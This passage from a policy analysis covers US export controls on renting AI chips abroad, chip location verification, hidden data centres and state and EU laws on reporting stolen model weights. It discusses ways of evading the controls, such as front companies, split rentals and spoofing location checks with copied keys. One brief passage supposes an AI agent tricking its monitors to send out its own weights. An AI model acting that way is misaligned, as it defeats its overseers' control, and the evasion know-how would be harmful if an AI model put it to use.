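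The threshold doesn't prevent fine-tuning. A real fine-tuning job would run less efficiently than the table assumes, and a developer would repeat it many times, but even a thousand repetitions would take only about three weeks. The threshold doesn't prevent training a good model either. A developer that knew how to train Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch's index, could do so below the threshold in seven months. It would also need compute for experiments and failed runs, which Epoch's estimate for the final model doesn't include. But if training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, a run that takes seven months now will take about four weeks two years from now.

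The number better fits running models at scale. If each copy of a model needs 36 H100s and produces 10,000 tokens a second, 757 H100s can run 21 copies and produce about 18 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 18,000 programmers who each use a million tokens a day, but not for a consumer service with tens of millions of regular users. A hacking group would need only a copy or two. BIS describes the threshold as a level of compute usable for "training or running" advanced models, but gives no calculation for either. The 12 million figure makes some sense as a limit on large commercial services and on research programmes that run many experiments at once, but little sense as a limit on the cyberattacks and weapons work that BIS lists among its reasons.

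Another possible justification for a low threshold is that it makes it harder to assemble a big cluster from small centres. A developer that stayed just under the limit at every site would need 215 unlinked centres to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, and 29 to match GPT-5's. If the threshold were ten times as high, it would need 22 and three respectively. BIS has not given this reason, but it supports the threshold better than an argument based on what a single centre could train.

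The count also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for an hour exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 757 for a year gets more than 6,000 times as much computing without reaching it. A limit on chip-hours over, say, 90 days would better reflect how much training a customer could do. But BIS would then need usage records, while an operator can work out a contract's TPP on the day it signs.

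### Ten centres and a front company

Suppose that a Chinese developer rents 7,570 H100s, 757 from each of ten unconnected centres with different owners. No centre exceeds the threshold, so the new control doesn't seem to require a licence. The older control doesn't either, as long as 757 H100s are no more than half of each centre's compute.

A developer that rents ten centres can run ten times as many copies of a model as one centre would allow. It loses almost nothing by splitting them up, because the copies don't need to exchange data. A single training run is harder to split. In 90 days the ten centres could perform about $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took, but only if the developer connected them well enough to keep the chips busy. Connecting them might also make them "linked", since the definition includes digital connections. It isn't clear whether the definition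 applies when the developer's software connects the centres and the operators have no arrangement with one another. Operators who don't know about the connection may also lack the knowledge that the rule requires.

BIS can act against a particular arrangement of this kind by sending a company an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June, requiring a licence for specified chips. But BIS first has to find out about the arrangement, and no operator knows what a customer rents elsewhere. The obvious solution is to count each customer's total across all operators, which would require every operator to report large rentals to one office. This total would be harder for an operator to measure than the present threshold, but it would correspond more closely to what the customer can do.

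An entrepreneur in Singapore could start a company with no Chinese shareholders, rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand and train models for a developer in Beijing. The rule is clearly meant to cover this arrangement despite the company's ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which extends the requirement to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps train them or provides models to it.

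It is much less certain that anyone would notice. The presumption of knowledge applies when a data centre refuses to answer questions, but a competent front company would give false answers to all of them. The operator would then pass a complete file to the chip supplier, and nothing in it would make either of them suspicious, though a careful operator might still ask why a company with four employees and no product needs 5,000 chips. Katten recommends that contracts restrict resale and let the operator audit the customer and suspend its service. Those rights would help once someone suspects a problem, but an audit of the front company's books may not reveal whose model is on the chips.

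The word "providing" could also extend the rule well beyond front companies. For example, an American developer might run its model on rented chips in Japan and sell API access to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. If that counts as providing a model, the data centre may need a licence. This would be another way for export controls to cover some of the query access that lawyers argued about in June. If it doesn't count, a front company could keep the model on its own account and sell the Beijing developer unlimited queries.

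### Whether renting out a chip is an export

The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 advisory opinion in which the department concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a user creates controlled technology on the provider's computers and downloads it.

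The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would expressly extend export controls to certain forms of remote access. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, an article on a data-centre vendor's blog, a House committee approved the bill by 51 votes to none, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026. It has not become law, and if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the law. That premise weakens the case that BIS already has this power but doesn't settle the question, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

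BIS answers the objection by saying that the rule controls chips, which are undoubtedly goods. It already restricts exports based on how the buyer will use the item, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That reasoning seems fairly strong for a new shipment. If a supplier wants to send 5,000 H100s to a centre that will rent them to a Chinese company, the shipment is an export and BIS can attach a condition to it.

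The argument is weaker for chips already installed. When an operator signs a new customer, nothing crosses a border or changes hands, so BIS has to call the change of use a transfer. It is weaker still for services that existed before the rule. An operator that already provides a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant volume", although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume it means more than 12 million TPP. According to WilmerHale, BIS also doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

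Katten points out that the rule exempts recommender systems, but the preamble suggests that operators already serving them may continue for only 90 days without a licence. During the 90-day transition, another customer that already rents 20,000 H100s could perform about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak, almost as much as Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

BIS's interpretation of the older control is also disputed. In the preamble, BIS maintains that the control has covered remote use by a restricted company with more than half of a centre's compute since it began in 2023, and that companies that broke it "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the earlier advice could fairly object to being punished for crossing a line it couldn't have known about. BIS could reply that its advice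 concerned the service of renting out chips, while the 2023 control concerned exporting chips on someone's behalf. That distinction is real, but it would have helped operators more if BIS had explained it in 2023.

### Supporters, data-centre operators and governments

Supporters of the rule argue that a chip in Malaysia can train the same model for a Chinese company as a chip in Shanghai, so a ban on selling the chip achieves little if the company can rent it. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it.

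The rule still treats renting more leniently than buying. BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to restricted companies. The difference is reasonable, because an operator can end a lease, but a chip is hard to recover once it is in Shanghai. Case-by-case review means that the effect of the 12 million threshold depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants above it. If BIS approves most applications, the threshold will work more like a tripwire that starts a review than a limit.

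Data-centre operators object mainly to the cost and uncertainty. They have to measure the TPP available to each customer across linked sites and find out what their customers' customers are doing, often under contracts that give them no right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that operators must have the licence by 17 February, not just have applied for it, and that the comment period doesn't delay when they must comply. The rule doesn't specify whether to combine the TPP available to separate restricted customers, so a cautious operator will probably combine it and turn some customers away. Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks before financing data centres, so the uncertainty may also make them more expensive to build.

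The five countries that now need licences complain that the rules put their companies at a competitive disadvantage. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia after filling in a monthly report, while a Malaysian rival must apply for a licence and wait. A data centre in Europe can generally keep buying chips for ordinary customers without a licence. BIS answers that the five countries present a higher risk of diversion, and it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews applications. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

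Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help to show how many chips are in the country and roughly how heavily they are used, but not who is renting them.

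## Finding chips that have been moved or rented out

A rule about where chips may go is useful only if someone can find out when it is broken. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, with chips diverted somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". To find such chips, a manufacturer can check each chip's location remotely, or investigators can search company records, buildings and electricity bills for signs of them.

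### Locating a chip by signal delay

Suppose that a verifier wants to know whether a chip is still near Singapore. A reference server there sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key held in its hardware, and the server times the reply. The operator can't prepare the signature in advance because the number is different each time. Light covers about 200 km a millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ to the chip in kilometres satisfies

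$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, assuming the signal travels through fibre. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km a millisecond, which raises the limit to 750 km. China's island province of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so either limit rules out Hainan.

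A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes southern China but also the building next door. The chip may be in that building, behind a slow firewall or on a line that takes a long detour. Because these delays can only add time, the verifier can repeat the test and keep the shortest result. The time the chip takes to sign its reply is also included, so 2 milliseconds of signing can make the chip appear up to 200 km further away than it is.

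Honest operators can therefore pass only if a reference server is fairly close to them. A centre 900 km away can't reply over fibre in less than 9 milliseconds, however good its equipment. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That isn't enough to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait, but it is easily enough to tell either from China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes country-level location as the aim, and reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

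A smuggler can't make a signal travel faster than light, but he might copy the chip's private key. A computer in Singapore could then use the key to sign the random numbers while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with location checks, and they think chips probably need better tamper protection before anyone can rely on them.

Disconnecting the chip is much easier. The verifier then has to treat a missing reply as an alarm, although the usual cause will be a fault or a closed network. If 100,000 chips must reply once a week and 0.1 per cent of those in authorised use fail to, there are about 100 false alarms a week. But smugglers tend to want chips in bulk, so the verifier could start by checking sites where dozens of chips stop replying at the same time and don't resume for several days.

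Location checks don't help find chips that have been rented out. A chip in Kuala Lumpur rented to a developer in Beijing will pass every check, because it hasn't moved.

### What Nvidia's software collects

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance service. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program reports power use, temperature, workload, faults and network connections to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's technical introduction describes the program as read-only, and the company has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

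The service also includes attestation, a check that a chip is genuine and nobody has altered its low-level software. The chip signs a set of measurements with a certificate in its hardware, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but not attest. For those chips, operators could presumably modify the public code to report servers they no longer have.

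EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays together with server readings to judge whether a chip is where it should be. Nvidia's introduction doesn't mention signal delay, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. So outsiders can't tell whether the check relies on physical measurements of signal delay or mostly on what the operator's own server reports.

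On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. BIS will be able to audit the results. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, disclosed no penalty for refusing.

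Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about 0.5 per cent of them. Its share of Nvidia chips is presumably somewhat higher, since the count includes other manufacturers' chips. The first customers also chose to install the tool, and a company that volunteers for monitoring is probably not smuggling chips. The new requirement should improve on this, but it doesn't cover the server makers, resellers and private buyers who may handle a chip before it reaches a neocloud, or who may handle one that never does.

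Some companies may volunteer to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if they benefit from it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He also worried that the new American rules would vilify the whole region.

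### Tracking a chip and switching it off

Nvidia's position has changed a lot. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. That month Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, proposed that regulators require location tracking, and independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond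 to the magazine.

The industry's doubts about whether tracking can work at all now look weak. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the tracking bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s. It also complains that the trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology at that scale. The industry's objection about security is stronger, because a prototype that works for a cooperative owner is little evidence that the technology would withstand an owner with a laboratory and a strong reason to extract the key.

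Nvidia has a separate, stronger argument against remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which points out that the company's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. If Nvidia could switch off a chip remotely, so could anyone who stole the means to do so. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes Reber calling such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since PC Gamer reports that China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

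The argument applies much less to a chip that only reports its location. Someone who broke into that system would learn where data centres are, which is often public anyway, but couldn't stop a hospital's scanner. A rule could also limit disabling to data-centre chips, although an attacker who shut down thousands of them at once could still do great damage. Foster's original proposal would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, so a fault in the licensing system could have disabled honest customers' chips too. Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips, according to TechSpot, so someone still has to investigate in person after a failed check.

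Congress has mostly accepted this distinction. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act avoided requiring kill switches and prohibited features that would weaken a chip's security. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad, and manufacturers would have to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

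Even if the bill becomes law, it may not lead to signal-delay checks. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site inventory. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an operator can rearrange its racks before the inspector arrives. This seems right, because random checks of a few positions work only if the operator can't borrow replacements for the day.

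### Records, inspections and informants

Customer records and inspections can raise suspicion without settling whether chips were smuggled, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, shows. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that its general counsel decided to stop the sales after inspections of some shipments were blocked. Eighteen months later, Nvidia says it still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

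The blocked inspections worked as a tripwire because Nvidia could stop further sales without proving a violation. That is about as much as a seller can do by itself, but stopping sales did nothing about the chips Megaspeed already had.

An audit of serial numbers can help trace chips as well as count them. If an inspector finds a chip in Johor that Nvidia's records list under a company in Jakarta, she knows which buyer to question. Electricity bills give a rough check between visits. A centre with 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts when busy, so if a centre that declared that many never draws more than 3, either many of its chips are idle or it has far fewer than it declared. None of this evidence identifies the person using a rented chip. Fleet Intelligence could show 5,000 chips under steady heavy load for two months, which would suggest a large training run, but its readings wouldn't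 show who was using them. To identify users, investigators depend on the customer checks that BIS now expects, and on people who know when the answers to those checks are false.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful case, so a $100 million fine would bring at least $10 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not retaliate. The bill had passed the Senate by late May 2026 and went to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It is not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

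Paying informants looks like good value for detecting a front company or a hidden cluster, because an accountant or technician there may know what no instrument can measure. It works worst where all the staff are in China, because the United States cannot protect them and they are probably in danger from their own government.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Huang told shareholders in June that a data centre built from smuggled chips would be a dead end without Nvidia's continuing support, though smugglers' customers have evidently been willing to pay a lot for the chips. If he is right, requests for spare parts and software help would be another way to find them.

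### How many chips smugglers have moved

The public figures on smuggling measure different things, and none of those below is a direct count. The office of Mike Rounds, the senator who introduced the informants bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Those transactions total at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 a chip, excluding any undetected networks.

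In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. At the same assumed price, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, so this one case could involve more than twice the minimum for all eight networks. The charges are allegations, and Asianet Newsable's report doesn't explain how investigators discovered the alleged scheme. The method of discovery matters because a case that began with an informant would support a different policy from one that began with an audit. The same report mentions a November 2025 indictment alleging that three Chinese nationals sent chips through Thailand and Malaysia.

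Using production records, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

Many of those million untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that never announced their purchases, so they weren't necessarily smuggled. A million isn't an upper limit on smuggling either, because traced chips can also be smuggled. If a known company in Singapore bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent them to China, the records could still list them as traced. If the allegations are true, tens of thousands is a plausible minimum for the number smuggled, but these figures don't give a good estimate of the total.

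### Data centres too small to find

Someone who has lost track of a chip can still look for the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can be before that search fails. They divide the control of chips into three tasks:

- stopping known, monitored chips from being used for something forbidden
- making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites
- finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring

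They argue that the third task, finding hidden data centres, fails first as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, and can cut the power to a site as a last resort, so a lower threshold makes the first task more expensive but not impossible. The second task relies on a narrow supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the number of these companies, but it means inspectors must find smaller data centres, which are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

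The table below gives their findings on searching for sites and adds checks on individual chips for comparison. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the total computing capacity of the chips, whatever their type.

| Method | 10,000 (about 10 MW) | 1,000 (about 1 MW) | 100 (about 0.1 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Mostly work, because large cooling equipment on a small building stands out | Doubtful, because the chillers resemble a hotel's or hospital's | Fail, because the site fits in a 12-metre container |
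| Aerial images | Mostly work, if the state allows flights | Doubtful, for the same reason | Fail |
| Electricity records | Show the load, but factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones | Doubtful, because supermarkets and cold stores look alike | Fail among millions of ordinary businesses |
| Documents and informants | Many staff and permits to find | Fewer traces | Very few traces |
| Location checks and chip counts | Work on known chips | Work on known chips | Work on known chips |

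Satellites can't pick out small data centres because their cooling equipment is also common on other buildings. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s needs them but takes up only about 2,000 square metres, which makes it unusual, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 megawatt, operators use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on many supermarket roofs.

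The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes largely from one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images could probably detect smaller centres. However, nobody was trying to hide the sites in these results. An operator can conceal a centre by generating its own electricity or building underground, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

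Satellite images also don't show which chips are inside a building. If a smuggler sends 10,000 H100s to a large, well-known data centre in China, the centre looks the same from above as it would if it ran on Chinese chips.

Substantial training is possible below the 10-megawatt limit. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days. A site with 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would need about 170 days. If training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, then two years from now 1,250 chips will do what takes 10,000 today, and the sites that matter will become too small for anyone to see.

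Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view for different reasons. They recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because several small centres may be able to train a model together. Tracking is sensible for chips that haven't left the factory, since the manufacturer can register each one and build in a location check. It does little about the millions already sold, especially the Hopper chips that Fleet Intelligence can't attest. Those chips will become less useful as they age and break down, but for some years the best chance of finding the diverted ones will be a suspicious sales record or an employee who discloses what happened.

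## What companies and national law do when a line is crossed

Nobody can take back a copied weights file, so enforcement after a theft can't restore secrecy. But a prison sentence may deter other thieves, a fast search may find the file before the thief passes it on, and a warning may help other developers fix the vulnerability he used. The main exception is when the file is encrypted and the thief didn't get the key, because the developer can then keep the model secret by guarding the key.

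### Before and after the copy is complete

Copying may still be under way when a tripwire goes off. The developer can cut the connection, freeze the account that opened the file and search the logs for earlier transfers. If a thief is sending out a two-terabyte file of weights at 10 megabits a second and the developer cuts the connection after five days, the thief has 540 gigabytes, or 27 per cent of the weights, which is not enough to run the model. If the transfer turns out to be an approved backup, the developer can restart it and has lost little.

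Once a complete copy has left, cutting the connection no longer protects that model, although it may protect the next one. The developer has to find out which model was taken and replace every password and key the thief could have seen. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer can use the original to look for the flaws a thief would find and give software makers time to fix them. But software makers, and other developers who may be targeted next, can act only if someone tells them about the theft.

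### What developers must report

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report a "critical safety incident". The European Union's code of practice places a similar duty on companies that sign it. The table uses the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York Assembly's amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European deadlines come from a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

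| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone accesses, alters or copies out weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results | The same | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | 5 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 2 days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
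| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, as in California | The EU's AI Office |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Enforcement under the AI Act |

Both state laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer of a covered model must report, but the attorney general can seek these penalties only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. For a company just above that figure, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

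Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling it.

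### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

Suppose a developer discovers on 10 March that someone copied the weights of its best model a week earlier. It doesn't know who did it, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

California's law doesn't require a report of the theft yet, because unauthorised copying is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it only speeds up reports of critical safety incidents. This fits badly with the legislature's finding that timely reporting is essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

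If a gang used the stolen model in September to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering that the theft had led to the death. The developer might never discover this, and so never have to report it, because a thief who runs the model on his own computers leaves the developer little evidence. If the gang instead cost businesses $5 billion without injuring anybody, the law apparently would not require a report. It has a separate category for catastrophes, but the only cyberattacks this seems to cover are those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

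One part of the definition applies before any harm occurs. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer would probably have to report straight away if an AI agent tricked its monitors and sent out its own weights, but not if a spy took the same weights.

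New York's original law would probably have covered the theft. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The incident also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. The governor signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. Under the amending bill, as under California's law, developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft has led to an injury. The amending bill keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses how much this differs from California's 15 days.

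The EU code does best in this case. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer that had signed the code would probably have to report it by 15 March. This is not certain because, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents and so gives companies some leeway.

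Even a prompt report may not reach other developers who need it. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California lets officials share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not provide for warning other developers. The public will get an annual summary without names, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. If a thief exploited a flaw in software that several developers use, the others might first learn of it from that summary.

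Legislators could require developers to report some unauthorised access without waiting for an injury. For example, a developer could have 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that a usable copy of a covered model has left its approved sites. That should happen rarely, so a small state office would have few reports to read. There is a reasonable case against making developers report every unauthorised access. The office could receive hundreds of reports about events such as an employee opening a weights file an hour after her permission expires, and a collection of reports about weak points in developers' security would be worth stealing.

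### What companies promise to do

A developer can also promise to stop work if it can't protect its weights, so that it doesn't train a more valuable model that it can't guard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

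There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops while less careful rivals carry on, the most capable model may soon be on a server that is easier to break into. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and it would have to do so when it had the most to lose by stopping. The condition also works badly for theft. If a rival steals the weights, the developer loses most of its lead, and with it the case for pausing, just after the theft has shown that the developer's security was inadequate.

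State law gives some of these promises legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million, and New York's amended law has a similar provision. However, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

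The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is weaker still. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might well notice that a company's weight security had weakened, but could not sue the company for breaking the accord.

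Outsiders would probably learn of a broken promise from the company itself or from an employee. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed gaps in the monitoring of its agents in its own risk report. California forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk includes risks from how a developer stores its models. An engineer on the weight-security team who knew of a concealed theft would therefore probably be protected if she reported it before it harmed anyone, even though her employer would have no duty to report it.

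This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation. The state also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that kept quiet about a theft would face less legal risk than one that assured the public its weights were secure.

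### The Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a useful test of what criminal law can do about an insider. He took documents describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, but no model weights. The dates below come from the US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), and were allegations at the time.

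| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| 2 May 2023 | This series of uploads ends, after more than 500 files |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted every copy |
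| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive, checks his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out a search, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

Google found the earlier uploads 19 months after they began. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second could have sent out a two-terabyte weights file three times. Google presumably watches its weights more closely than its design documents, so this comparison is pessimistic. Still, the company had many of the usual defences, including software that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Ding copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. The network history revealed the uploads when somebody checked it, but it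 hadn't prompted anyone to check sooner.

The charges later grew, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* put the number of files at more than 1,000. In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

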